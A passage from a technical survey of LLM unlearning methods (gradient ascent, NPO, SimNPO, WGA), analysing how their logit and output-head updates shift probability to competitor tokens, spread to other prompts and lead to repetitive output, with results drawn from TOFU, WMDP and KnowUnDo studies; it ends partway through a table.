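A single weight for the answer cannot correct this imbalance. While most of the answer is intact, its total loss of log-probability stays small, and a token that has already collapsed continues to receive nearly full pushes. Once a few tokens have lost enough log-probability, the weight drops for all the others, including any that still reveal the fact to be forgotten. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticises NPO for being unable to adjust individual tokens. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) objects that punctuation and articles come under the same pressure as the tokens that carry the knowledge. These tokens do share the same weight, but the resulting steps differ, since a comma predicted at 0.999 gets a logit push of only $0.001\eta W$.

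Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues introduced, gives each token its own weight, the token's current probability raised to a power $\alpha$. The logit step becomes

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\, p_y^{\alpha}(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_y^{\alpha} p_v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the step that lowers the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ to forget 1% or 5% of the TOFU authors and $\alpha = 7$ to forget 10%. At $\alpha = 5$, the weight is 0.59 when the target's probability is 0.9 but 0.03 when it is 0.5, so unlearning at each position slows sharply around the point where the target stops being the most likely token. They also applied NPO's formula to each token separately (TNPO), comparing the token's current probability with its original one. Both variants change how far the probabilities at each position move, but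 the leading competitor at any one position still gains the most.

Finer-grained weights seem to work better. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged WGA-style weights over groups of tokens, whole answers or whole batches. Averaging over whole answers or batches noticeably weakened the forgetting. They also had people mark the important tokens in TOFU's answers, and found that these tended to be the less likely ones, which WGA weights least. The method in *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead learns which tokens matter and reweights the tokens inside NPO's log-ratio, keeping their total weight equal to the length of the answer.

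Length is the concern of SimNPO, the variant that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Simplicity Prevails*. It drops the original model from the loss and divides the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens $|y|$. With its optional margin parameter set to zero, as is usual, the weight on GA's gradient is

$$W' = \frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}, \qquad \bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

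where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The slowdown now depends on how likely a typical token is, whatever the length of the answer. In NPO, the corresponding exponent is $\beta|y|$, so $\beta = 0.1$ on a 40-token answer acts like an exponent of 4 on the typical token. SimNPO needs a much larger $\beta$ to slow down as abruptly. As $\beta$ goes to zero it becomes GA with each answer weighted by $1/|y|$.

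Fan and colleagues criticise NPO for two reasons. During the first epoch, its weights cluster around 1 for all answers, so it behaves much like GA, and the model's general usefulness drops early. It also unlearns unevenly. After a run on 5% of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. They conclude that NPO forgets short answers too little, and their other results favour that reading. SimNPO, which pushes short answers harder, raised overall forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, and retraining the NPO model on the shortest answers undid its unlearning faster than retraining it on random ones. The gap in forget quality is ambiguous by itself, because the metric penalises a departure from the retrained model in either direction. The arithmetic above would suggest that NPO forgets short answers too much, since their tokens must fall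 further before the weight drops.

SimNPO is less clearly an improvement in general. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with it often drift far from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss, and attributes this to the missing reference model. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU and WMDP. Their TOFU results in the table are for Llama-2-7B with 5% of the authors to be forgotten. Extraction strength is high when a model needs little of an answer as a hint to reproduce the rest. MMLU is a broad four-choice knowledge test, so chance level is 25%, as on WMDP.

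| | Extraction strength, retain set | Extraction strength, forget set | Forget quality | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.85 | $10^{-14}$ | 65% | 59% |
| GA | 0.21 | 0.00 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | 25% | 25% |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 53% | 56% |
| SimNPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | $10^{-4}$ | 35% | 34% |
| WGA | 0.66 | 0.0002 | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 25% | 30% |

Among the methods that keep reasonable performance on the retain set, WGA erases best on TOFU, but NPO comes much closer to the retrained model. These two standards for success usually agree, but here they favor different methods. A plausible reason is that a retrained model would still get much of each answer right, and NPO leaves more of the answer in place. On WMDP, the same gentle unlearning looks like failure, because the NPO model kept most of its knowledge of biology. NPO's weight also doesn't guarantee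 that unlearning will be gentle. In tests by Gu and colleagues, NPO cut a model's MMLU score from 58.5 to 43.7, almost as low as the 42.6 they measured for GradDiff.

### Forgetting against retention

Wang and colleagues devised the gradient effect, or G-effect, to find when in a run the damage happened, since final scores can't show this. At each step, they computed the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some set of texts. A negative value means the unlearning step makes those texts less likely. A good method would have strongly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or above on everything else.

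In one experiment, GA was run on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Its G-effect on the forget set fell to about $-3.5 \times 10^5$, with most of the drop between steps 20 and 40. The G-effect on the other texts was also negative, and of similar or greater size. Before step 20, however, the forgetting could outweigh the damage to the other texts, which suggests that GA's problem lies less in its early updates than in how far it goes.

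Wang and colleagues attribute GA's enormous G-effects to a factor of $1/p_y$, which appears when GA's gradient is written in terms of the probability instead of its logarithm, and which passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30. This factor doesn't enlarge the steps on the logits, because the derivative of $p_y$ with respect to its own logit is $p_y(1 - p_y)$. The factor cancels and leaves GA's usual gradient of $1 - p_y$, which is never more than one. The enormous G-effects must therefore come from the way the parameters act on the logits.

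NPO's G-effects were much smaller than GA's, for both forgetting and damage. At $\beta = 1$ or 2, forgetting clearly exceeded damage, but with smaller $\beta$ the results became more like GA's. The average weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0, which was much like stopping a GA run early.

Wang and colleagues asked whether NPO's weight does anything beyond early stopping, and found that it does a little. The weight tended to be larger for answers whose unlearning did little harm to other texts. But those answers also contributed less to the forgetting, and many updates that were both harmless and useful got small weights. Yang and colleagues dispute an "assumption" that NPO concentrates on key tokens, but the original finding was about whole answers, and NPO could not concentrate on tokens within an answer because it gives each answer a single weight. The token-wise version did better, with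 strong effects on the forget set and almost none elsewhere.

The G-effect is a first-order measure, so it ignores the curvature of the loss. The paper that introduces it also warns that likelihood can be a misleading guide to what a model knows. The G-effect records the fall in probability of the forget answers but not the rise in probability of whatever replaces them.

### Does NPO have a destination?

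Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked at the replacements. They wanted to know whether training that only pushes answers down nevertheless leads somewhere in particular, or whether each update shifts probability in a new direction. They call their method endpoint probing. It starts at the end of a run, by collecting the final model's own answers to a set of prompts. It then goes back to the saved checkpoints and asks whether the next update at each one would make those final answers more likely. The score is again a dot product,

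$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the prediction loss on the final answers. A positive score means that the update moves the model towards them.

The researchers ran NPO on the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, with 200 TOFU question-answer pairs to forget, $\beta = 0.1$ and no retain loss. Training took 70 steps, with a checkpoint every ten. To get the final answers, they gave the models reworded versions of the forget questions and chose the most likely token at each step. For both models, the average score was positive at every checkpoint. They take this as evidence of stable "target shaping", meaning that NPO steers the model towards particular replacements although its loss specifies none.

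Some of this is almost guaranteed. The run ended at the final answers, so its updates must have favoured them on balance. But the updates did not have to move consistently towards those answers, so it is still informative that the score never turned negative. When the same researchers probed proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains on a model's own fresh outputs, the scores hovered just below zero. The scores predicted actual one-step changes in likelihood well for DPO and PPO, but the researchers did not check this for NPO.

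The result is compatible with the claim that NPO does not specify where probability should go, provided the claim is about the loss, which does not favor any competing token over another. The direction comes from the model's existing probabilities. Each step raises the leading competitor most, which keeps it in the lead at the next step, so successive updates tend to point in a similar direction, as the logit arithmetic predicts.

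A positive score doesn't show that the final answers are good, because a run could score positively throughout whether it ended in sensible wrong answers or a single repeated word. Probing the same checkpoints with a retrained model's answers would be a better test of quality. The final answers may not be stable either. In the 3B model, the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which measures how closely their directions agree regardless of size, drifted towards zero during the run, and the researchers caution that the effect may not survive longer training. The effect may also differ with a retain loss. When they probed DPO, which combines a downward push with an upward one, the downward part showed no clear pull towards the final answers on prompts like those in training. On a different set of prompts, it opposed the final answers early in the run and favoured them only later.

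## How the output head spreads a token's gain to other prompts

The logit arithmetic so far assumed that an update could change each token's score at only one position. Training changes weights, and the model uses the same output head at every position of every prompt. If unlearning Montenegro's genre changes the output head's row for "Romance", it changes the score of "Romance" everywhere.

### Changes to the head and to the hidden state

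A logit is the dot product $w_i \cdot h$, so GA can change it by moving the token's row in the head, the hidden state, or both. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the rows change by

$$\Delta w_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y)\,h, \qquad \Delta w_v = +\eta\, p_v\, h.$$

The update moves the target's row backwards along $h$ and each competitor's row forwards along $h$ in proportion to that competitor's probability. At the forget prompt, this changes the logits by the same amounts as before, multiplied by $\lVert h\rVert^2$.

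The layers below the head receive a different signal. If $h$ could move freely, GA would change it by

$$\Delta h = \eta\,(1-p_y)\,(\bar w_c - w_y), \qquad \bar w_c = \frac{1}{1-p_y}\sum_{v\neq y} p_v w_v.$$

The hidden state $h$ moves away from the target's unembedding vector and towards the probability-weighted average of the competitors' vectors. In a real model, the earlier layers compute $h$, so changes to their weights can only approximate this movement.

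For small steps the two effects add up to

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\big(\lVert h\rVert^2 I + W W^\top\big)\,(p - e_y),$$

where $W$ is the head's matrix, $I$ the identity matrix, $p$ the vector of probabilities and $e_y$ a vector with a one at the target and zeros elsewhere. The first term comes from the head and rewards competitors for being likely. The second comes from the hidden state and depends on how the tokens' unembedding vectors are arranged.

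The two terms can disagree. The table uses made-up unembedding vectors with two coordinates, a hidden state of (1.5, 1) and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Token | Vector | Probability | Logit change from the head | Logit change from the hidden state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Historical" (target) | (2, 1) | 0.703 | −0.097 | −0.060 | −0.156 |
| "History" | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.201 | +0.065 | −0.044 | +0.021 |
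| "Romance" | (0, 2) | 0.095 | +0.031 | −0.002 | +0.029 |
| "gravel" | (−1, −1) | 0.001 | +0.000 | +0.030 | +0.031 |

"History" is the leading competitor, so it gains the most from the head. But its vector points in almost the same direction as the target's, so it loses most of that gain when the hidden state moves away. "Gravel" gains almost nothing from the head, but its logit rises the most overall because its vector points away from the target's. Its probability is still only about 0.001 after the step, so a rise like this matters only if it repeats over many steps.

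This weakens the earlier argument that a close synonym of the target will gain the lost probability. A synonym gains more when it is likely, but it gains less the more closely its unembedding vector resembles the target's.

### A gain that reaches other prompts

Let $h'$ be the hidden state at some other prompt. The change to the head alone moves the logits there by

$$\Delta z'_v = \eta\, p_v\,(h\cdot h'), \qquad \Delta z'_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y)\,(h\cdot h').$$

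The probabilities $p_v$ and $p_y$ still come from the forget prompt. The other prompt therefore receives a scaled copy of the forget prompt's logit changes, whatever the right answer there may be. If the two hidden states have the same length, the scale is their cosine similarity. For small steps and a positive dot product, a competitor gains probability at the other prompt if

$$p_v > \sum_i p_i\, p'_i - p'_y,$$

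so what counts is how popular the token is at the forget prompt.

In the five-step GA run described earlier, competitor A ended up with nearly all the probability. The target's logit fell by 3.55, while the logits of A, B, C and D rose by 2.71, 0.59, 0.20 and 0.05. Suppose all five tokens are genres and a second prompt asks about a retained author who writes in genre C.

| Second prompt | Target | A | B | C (correct) | D |
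|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| After, similarity 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.895 | 0.010 |
| After, similarity 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.159 | 0.011 | 0.817 | 0.008 |
| After, similarity 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.341 | 0.010 | 0.642 | 0.006 |

When the two prompts' hidden states are nearly unrelated, the model's answer hardly changes. When their similarity is 0.9, the model would name genre A about a third of the time for an author who was not included in the unlearning run.

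Hidden states tend to be similar. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden states from different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) reports high cosine similarities even between hidden states from unrelated questions in a Qwen2.5-7B model, and others have found high similarities in many transformers. The first result gives only the sign of the dot products, and the second covers all layers, while the output head reads only the last. Still, both suggest that hidden states share a large common component.

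Each hidden state is the sum of that component, $m$, and a part specific to its prompt. If the specific parts are unrelated, $h\cdot h'$ is roughly $\lVert m\rVert^2$ for every pair of prompts. To that extent, the update acts like adding a constant to token $v$'s logit on every prompt.

Summing over the positions $n$ of a whole forget set shows when this constant becomes large:

$$\Delta w_v = \eta \sum_n \big(p_v^{(n)} - \mathbb{1}[y_n = v]\big)\, h_n.$$

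Here $\mathbb{1}[y_n = v]$ is one if $v$ is the target at position $n$ and zero otherwise. Along the common direction, the row moves in proportion to the expected count of $v$ under the model minus its actual count. In a model that fits the forget set well, the two counts are nearly equal, so the upward and downward pushes cancel at first. Once some token dominates the predictions at many positions, its expected count far exceeds its actual count, and its logit rises on all prompts. Damage to other prompts should therefore be mild early in a run and grow later, as it did in the GA run that Wang and colleagues analysed with the G-effect.

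Under the formula for the rows, an upward push changes the head by the same amounts as a downward push, with the opposite sign. The formula therefore does not support Ren's argument that downward pushes spread widely while upward pushes stay local, or in his words, "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Their effects accumulate differently because upward pushes raise a different target at each position and fade as that target becomes likely, while downward pushes keep raising whichever tokens are most likely.

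His measurements show the gain reaching other contexts. During DPO, he fed the model training questions followed by random responses and recorded the model's most likely token at each position. The log-likelihood of these tokens rose throughout training, and also rose when the model read the preferred response.

Xiang and colleagues compared GA with NPO. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned a model on one language, and unlearned a few authors in the same or another language. A separate model scored how well the answers matched the truth, from 0 to 100. For Gemma2-9B, they report 20 cases in which the questions were in the fine-tuning language and the unlearning was in a different one. In these cases, the score on the forget set fell by an average of 57 points under GA and 27 under NPO. When the unlearning was in the fine-tuning language, the average fall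 was 74 points under GA and 80 under NPO.

GA's effect therefore spread about twice as far without causing more forgetting on its target. But these were single runs, and the version of NPO tested used a reference model that had not been trained on TOFU. NPO's weight on an answer falls to 1 only when the answer has become as unlikely as it is under that reference model. The questions also covered the same facts in another language, so the scores can't distinguish forgetting of a shared fact from an effect that would reach any prompt.

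### Frozen, adapted and tied heads

Freezing the head removes the $\lVert h\rVert^2 I$ term. The remaining change,

$$\Delta z = \eta\, W W^\top (p - e_y),$$

depends on the model's probabilities only through the hidden state's movement towards the average of the unembedding vectors. A likely competitor no longer gains just for being likely. The model also can't move its logits freely, since the head of Llama-2-7B computes 32,000 of them from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Freezing doesn't confine the effect to the forget prompt, because all prompts also share the layers below. Spread through those layers follows no formula as simple as a dot product of two final hidden states.

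Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. They usually attach these corrections to the attention and feed-forward layers, which leaves the head frozen. If they do adapt the head, training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so that the first step changes the logits at another prompt by

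$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(p - e_y)\,(Ah \cdot Ah').$$

When the output head is trained with LoRA, the only difference from full training is that the dot product is between compressed hidden states. A random projection roughly preserves dot products up to a common factor, though less reliably at low rank, so LoRA on the head does little by itself to stop the forget prompt's changes from spreading to other prompts.

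Some models, including the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, use the same matrix for the output head and the input embeddings. In these models, updating the row for "Romance" also changes what the first layer receives whenever "Romance" appears in a prompt. Updates through the input embeddings also change the output rows for the words in the forget prompt. Llama-2-7B uses separate matrices, so results for its head may not carry over to models that share one.

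The optimizer matters as well. All the formulas above describe plain gradient descent, while most unlearning runs use AdamW. On the first step, its rescaling makes almost every nonzero gradient count equally, however small it is. If that step trains on a single position, each competitor's row moves by about $\eta$ in every coordinate, with the sign of the corresponding coordinate of $h$. Its logit then rises by

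$$\Delta z_v \approx \eta \sum_j |h_j|,$$

which is the same for every competitor. The competitors therefore keep their ratios, as Zhai and colleagues assumed for a different reason. Later steps and mixed batches complicate this, but it shows that the advantage of likely competitors in the head depends partly on the optimizer. The signal that reaches the lower layers still uses the original probabilities.

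### How the unembedding vectors pick the gainers

*Unintentional Unalignment* analyses the hidden-state effect for DPO. The theory treats both the head and the hidden states as trainable, and takes the limit of very small steps. For one prompt with a preferred token $y^+$ and a rejected token $y^-$, the log-probability of any third token $v$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$w_v\cdot(w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}) + \text{a term shared by all third tokens}.$$

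The third token's probability does not appear, because of the cancellation shown earlier. Third tokens differ only through the hidden state, which moves along the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembedding vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The difference may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. Since unembedding vectors often encode meaning as directions, the tokens that gain probability can be unrelated to the preferred token or even opposite to it.

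The researchers tested this with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three models to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated the experiment with ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable gainers |
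|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the tokens that gained notable probability were harmless variants of the preferred answer, differing in capitalisation or a leading space. When the answers had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning also gained probability. Because there was only one prompt and each answer was one token long, neither interference between examples nor answer length can explain this.

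The corresponding expression for GA, with the same assumptions, is

$$\Delta \log p_v = \eta\,\Big[p_v\lVert h\rVert^2 + w_v\cdot\Big(\sum_i p_i w_i - w_y\Big)\Big] + \text{a term shared by all competitors}.$$

Like DPO, GA produces a movement away from the rejected token's vector, with the forget target as the rejected token. GA replaces DPO's pull towards the preferred token with a pull towards the average vector of all the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Under GA, the output head also favours likely competitors, an effect that cancels in DPO.

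Unlearning "Never" could therefore raise "No" because "No" is already likely, and "Yes" because its vector points away from that of "Never". The experiments did not use a downward push alone, so they do not show how often the second effect is larger. The second effect should be weakest when the model has a confident second choice.

For longer answers, the theory adds the dot products between hidden states. Lowering a rejected token at one position changes the log-probability of a preferred token at another by

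$$-\eta\,\big[(e_{y^+} - p')\cdot(e_{y^-} - p)\big]\,(h\cdot h'),$$

as far as the head is concerned, where $p'$ and $h'$ belong to the preferred token's position. The researchers found that the factor in square brackets was mostly positive across three models and two datasets. Since the dot products are mostly positive too, pushing down one answer usually pushes down other answers to the same prompt.

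They built a similarity score from this result, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h_k^+\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{k} h_k^-\Big) - \Big\lVert\sum_k h_k^+\Big\rVert^2,$$

where the sums run over the positions of the preferred and rejected answers. To test it, they divided the examples in UltraFeedback by score, took five subsets of 512 and trained a model on each. In all three models, the higher the CHES score of a subset, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, nor did the similarity of the answers' last hidden states alone.

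The subtracted part of the score comes from the upward push on the preferred answer, which GA doesn't have. GA's score is therefore just the sum of dot products between the forget answer's hidden states and those of any answer we want to keep, and that sum is nearly always positive. A retain term can restore the upward push, but only for the answers in the retain set.

The effect can also reverse the meaning of whole answers. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, but it rose when they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores.

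### Word frequency as a shared direction

The common component $m$ adds the same amount, $w_v\cdot m$, to token $v$'s logit on every prompt. Without context, the best guess is based on how often words appear in ordinary text, so a well-trained model should give frequent tokens a high score from this term. Moving a hidden state along a direction that favours frequent tokens would make the model answer any question with words like "the" or "and".

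The final normalization, which rescales the hidden state just before the output head, can also favor a token on all prompts. Some versions add a learned constant vector $b$ to every hidden state, which adds $w_v\cdot b$ to token $v$'s logit on every prompt. GA would move $b$ by the sum of the hidden-state changes at all the forget positions, so whatever those changes have in common would become a permanent part of $b$. The Llama models use a version without this constant, so only the learned scale of each coordinate can change.

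Whether GA moves along a frequency direction should depend on the competitors. If the target is "Historical" and its competitors are "Romance" and "Mystery", the average of the competitors' vectors is probably no closer to the vectors of common words than the target's vector is. If the target is a rare surname and its competitors are "the" and "a", moving towards the competitors' average also means moving towards common words. As unlearning continues, tokens that are plausible at many forget positions are the most likely to accumulate gains from all of them, and these are often common words.

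Ren writes that the squeezing effect drives probability towards high-frequency tokens, and links this to the repetitive text that models produce after long DPO training. But he did not measure how common the model's top choices are in ordinary text, and a distribution can also sharpen around a rare word. A direct test would project the change in the last hidden state onto a direction that separates frequent from rare tokens, and check whether removing that part of the change prevents the drift towards frequent tokens.

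### What changes in which layers

Wang and colleagues also broke down the G-effect by layer for Llama-2-7B, again with 5% of the TOFU authors as the forget set. Under GA, the values were largest in the first third of the layers, much smaller in the middle and last thirds, and almost zero in the input embeddings. Late in the run, these values returned to near zero, while the output head's stayed large. Under NPO, the early layers again had stronger effects than the deep ones, but the output head's effect was negligible.

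The row updates account for the difference at the head. For one forget position, the head's part of the G-effect on that same position is

$$-\,W_{\mathrm{NPO}}\,\lVert p - e_y\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

where $W_{\mathrm{NPO}}$ is NPO's weight, and equals 1 for GA. As the target's probability approaches 0 and one competitor's approaches 1, $\lVert p - e_y\rVert^2$ approaches 2, so under GA the head's contribution settles at a high value. Under NPO the weight shrinks it towards zero. The formula doesn't require the rescaling of outputs that Wang and colleagues suggested as an explanation, although rescaling may also occur.

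It is less obvious why the other layers' values fade under GA, since the signal that reaches $h$ also persists. The final normalization may contribute, because its derivative shrinks as its input vector grows longer. A run that lengthens this vector would therefore weaken the gradients of all the layers below.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that unlearning affects shallow layers more. However, they used AdamW, which can move weights with small gradients about as much as weights with large ones, so a large G-effect doesn't mean that the weights moved far.

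Xiang and colleagues instead compared a Qwen2.5-7B model's hidden states at the last prompt token before and after unlearning, using the same questions. The cosine similarity stayed very high through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, apart from a somewhat larger drop for Chinese, and then fell sharply. They conclude that unlearning acts mainly in the late layers that turn a retrieved fact into words.

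The two results are compatible, because a hidden state at layer 25 reflects changes to the weights of all 25 layers. Small changes in early layers can grow through later ones, so late divergence doesn't show that the late weights changed most. The methods also differed, since the layer curves come from DPO training in which the preferred answer was a variant of "I don't know". A model that has learned to begin its answer differently must differ in its last layers, whereas GA doesn't train the model toward a preferred answer.

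A second measurement suggests that unlearning changes the early layers too. Xiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all forget questions, before and after unlearning. For most languages, the distance between the two averages was about the same at every layer. The distance for individual questions grew towards the output. They interpret this as a shift common to all questions throughout the network, plus a question-specific change that appears in the later layers.

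They then tested whether the common shift affects the answers, this time including GA and NPO. They unlearned a different group of authors, averaged the resulting change in the hidden states over English questions, and subtracted this direction from the hidden states of the original unlearned model as it answered. In Gemma2-9B, the best recovery scores on English questions were 56% after GA and 69% after NPO, and between 42% and 81% across the other languages. These scores are upper limits because they chose the best strength and layer for each language. In the main DPO experiments, random directions of the same size recovered much less.

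The direction came from other authors' questions, so GA and NPO must shift hidden states similarly across forget sets. Correcting the hidden states along this direction also restored many answers while the unlearned head stayed in place. Changes to the head's rows therefore can't account for all of the forgetting, although the correction may have compensated for some of those changes. Neither the G-effect nor the hidden-state curves measure how far the rows moved. Swapping the output heads of the original and unlearned models would measure the contributions of the head and the hidden states more directly.

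## From related answers to one repeated word

Gradients and hidden states show how an update spreads, but not what the unlearned model writes. Its faulty answers tend to either reword the answer it was supposed to forget or repeat a single word up to the length limit. A GA run can move towards rewording early on and still end in repetition.

### The likeliest alternatives gain first

Li and colleagues tracked whole answers while Llama 3.2 1B unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors. Before training, they collected varied answers to the forget questions from the original model using beam search, which extends several likely partial answers side by side. They sorted these answers by probability into a high band (the top 20%), a middle band (the next 40%) and a low band (the rest). A separate language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the forgotten one, and the high band came closest.

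During unlearning, the log-probability of the high band rose at first under both GA and NPO, while that of the forgotten answers fell. The high band later collapsed under GA but kept its gain under NPO. This agrees with the logit arithmetic, in which the leading competitors gain first and NPO follows nearly the same path as GA, but more slowly.

The NPO model's answers were nearly as close in meaning to the forgotten answers as the high band was, and closer than the middle band. A retrained model's answers were considerably less close. Any model can work out part of an answer from the question, but the gap between the two models indicates that NPO also left some of the forgotten information in place.

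It is less clear how much of the lost probability the high band received. An answer that goes from one in a million to one in 100,000 gains 2.3 nats, which stands out on a log scale, but it still has almost no probability. Beam search also returns only likely answers, so even the low band contains plausible ones, and one word repeated a hundred times would not be in any band. When GA's high band collapsed, the probability probably went to text outside the tracked set, which the experiment could not identify. The ratings also have a weakness, because the judge's instructions defined a 5 as both identical meaning and successful unlearning.

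### An answer that still contains "English"

Li and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with answers from Llama 3.2 1B. One question is about which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer is that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." Another question is about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, a mechanic and a florist. After GA, the model wrote "always" over and over.

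| | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, language question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| NPO, language question | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GA, parents question | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lower values on all three scores count as stronger forgetting. Probability is the geometric mean of the original answer's token probabilities. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the new answer and the original. The truth score compares false answers with a reworded true one and reaches zero when the false answers are, on average, at least as likely as the true one.

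GA did perfectly by these scores, although its output is useless. The NPO answer gives the whole fact but gets only 0.20 on ROUGE-L, because the only words it shares with the original sentence are "writes", "in" and "English". The truth score is less misleading here than Li and colleagues suggest. A value of 0.34 means that false answers were still only about two-thirds as likely as the true one.

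The fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.06 is a loss of 2.8 nats per token, or 56 nats for an answer of 20 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, this would cut NPO's weight to less than 1% of its starting value, so training would have almost stopped lowering this answer's probability. "English" could survive because the loss directly lowers its probability only after the original wording, "typically writes her books in". The unlearned model began with "She" instead of the author's name and reached "English" through wording that the loss never scored. Because the weights are shared, training also lowers the probability of "English" somewhat after other wording, but evidently not enough in this case.

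A model that had never heard of Hsiao Yun-Hwa might also guess English, so this example is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Several of the other NPO examples, from Llama 3.1 8B, have a similar problem because the question gives away much of the answer. In a more convincing example, the model was asked for another book by Xin Lee Williams with the same theme as "The Town That Drowned". The NPO model still gave the exact title, "The Village That Vanished", although its probability score was only 0.17.

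The contrast between "English" and "always" may not come from the two forget losses alone. The same NPO answer also appears in a comparison of methods that mostly use a retain loss, which plain GA lacks. In that comparison, GradDiff, which is GA plus a retain loss, answered the language question with "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English." Adding a retain loss therefore kept GA from collapsing on this question but did not make it forget.

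Without one, the repeated word appeared in answers to every kind of prompt. After GA, Llama 3.1 8B produced "always" when asked about a forgotten author, a retained author, who wrote *Norwegian Wood*, and which city the Acropolis is in. About 125 updates were enough to cause this (ten passes over 400 question-answer pairs in batches of 32).

### What becomes of the runner-up

*ReLearn* looks at single tokens instead of whole answers, comparing the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning the private facts in KnowUnDo. The original Llama-2-7B-chat model gave several tokens high probability. After NPO, the token that had ranked second ranked first. After GA, the top five looked random. *ReLearn* concludes that unlearning first suppresses the target token, which makes another likely and possibly sensitive token the most probable, and then suppresses the new top tokens too, until the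 probability has moved to unrelated tokens.

The first part of this account fits the likelihood bands. The second part is harder to establish from these data, because the comparison uses the final models of two methods rather than successive checkpoints of one run. The GA model may have passed through a stage like the NPO model's, but nobody tracked its top five tokens during unlearning.

Neither loss pushes a token down merely because it has become the most probable. A runner-up could still lose probability if it is the target at another position in the forget set, or if its unembedding vector resembles the target's, as the vector for "History" did in the earlier example. It could also lose probability without being pushed down, if another token gains faster.

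Gemma-2-2b-it showed a different pattern. The original model gave nearly all the probability to one token, and after unlearning the rest of the vocabulary shared it more evenly. *ReLearn* attributes this to the single peak, but the logit arithmetic suggests that the division of the remaining probability matters more. The gap between two competitors' logits grows by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$ per step. With $\eta = 1$, a step adds 0.5 to the gap if the top two competitors have 70% and 20%, but only 0.005 if many tokens share the probability and the top two have 2% and 1.5%. Competitors with similar probabilities can therefore stay similar for a long time, but they aren't always similar in a model with one dominant token. In the Montenegro example, "Historical" started at 0.934, and "Romance" was still far ahead of "Mystery".

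The two models also differ in size, training data and vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the peak. A better test would compare many positions in the same model, grouped by how the original model divided the remaining probability among the non-target tokens.

### Low perplexity and broken text

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token,

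$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token. Its inverse is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Fluent text usually has lower perplexity than gibberish, so researchers often take a low value as a sign of quality.

This can be badly wrong for unlearned models. The table gives results from *ReLearn* for Llama-2-7B-chat on KnowUnDo. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5. The forgetting rate is the share of answers that omit most of the key details or contradict the original answer, and the retention rate is the share that keep enough of the details without contradicting the original answer.

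| | Forgetting rate | Perplexity, forget set | Fluency, forget set | Retention rate | Fluency, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
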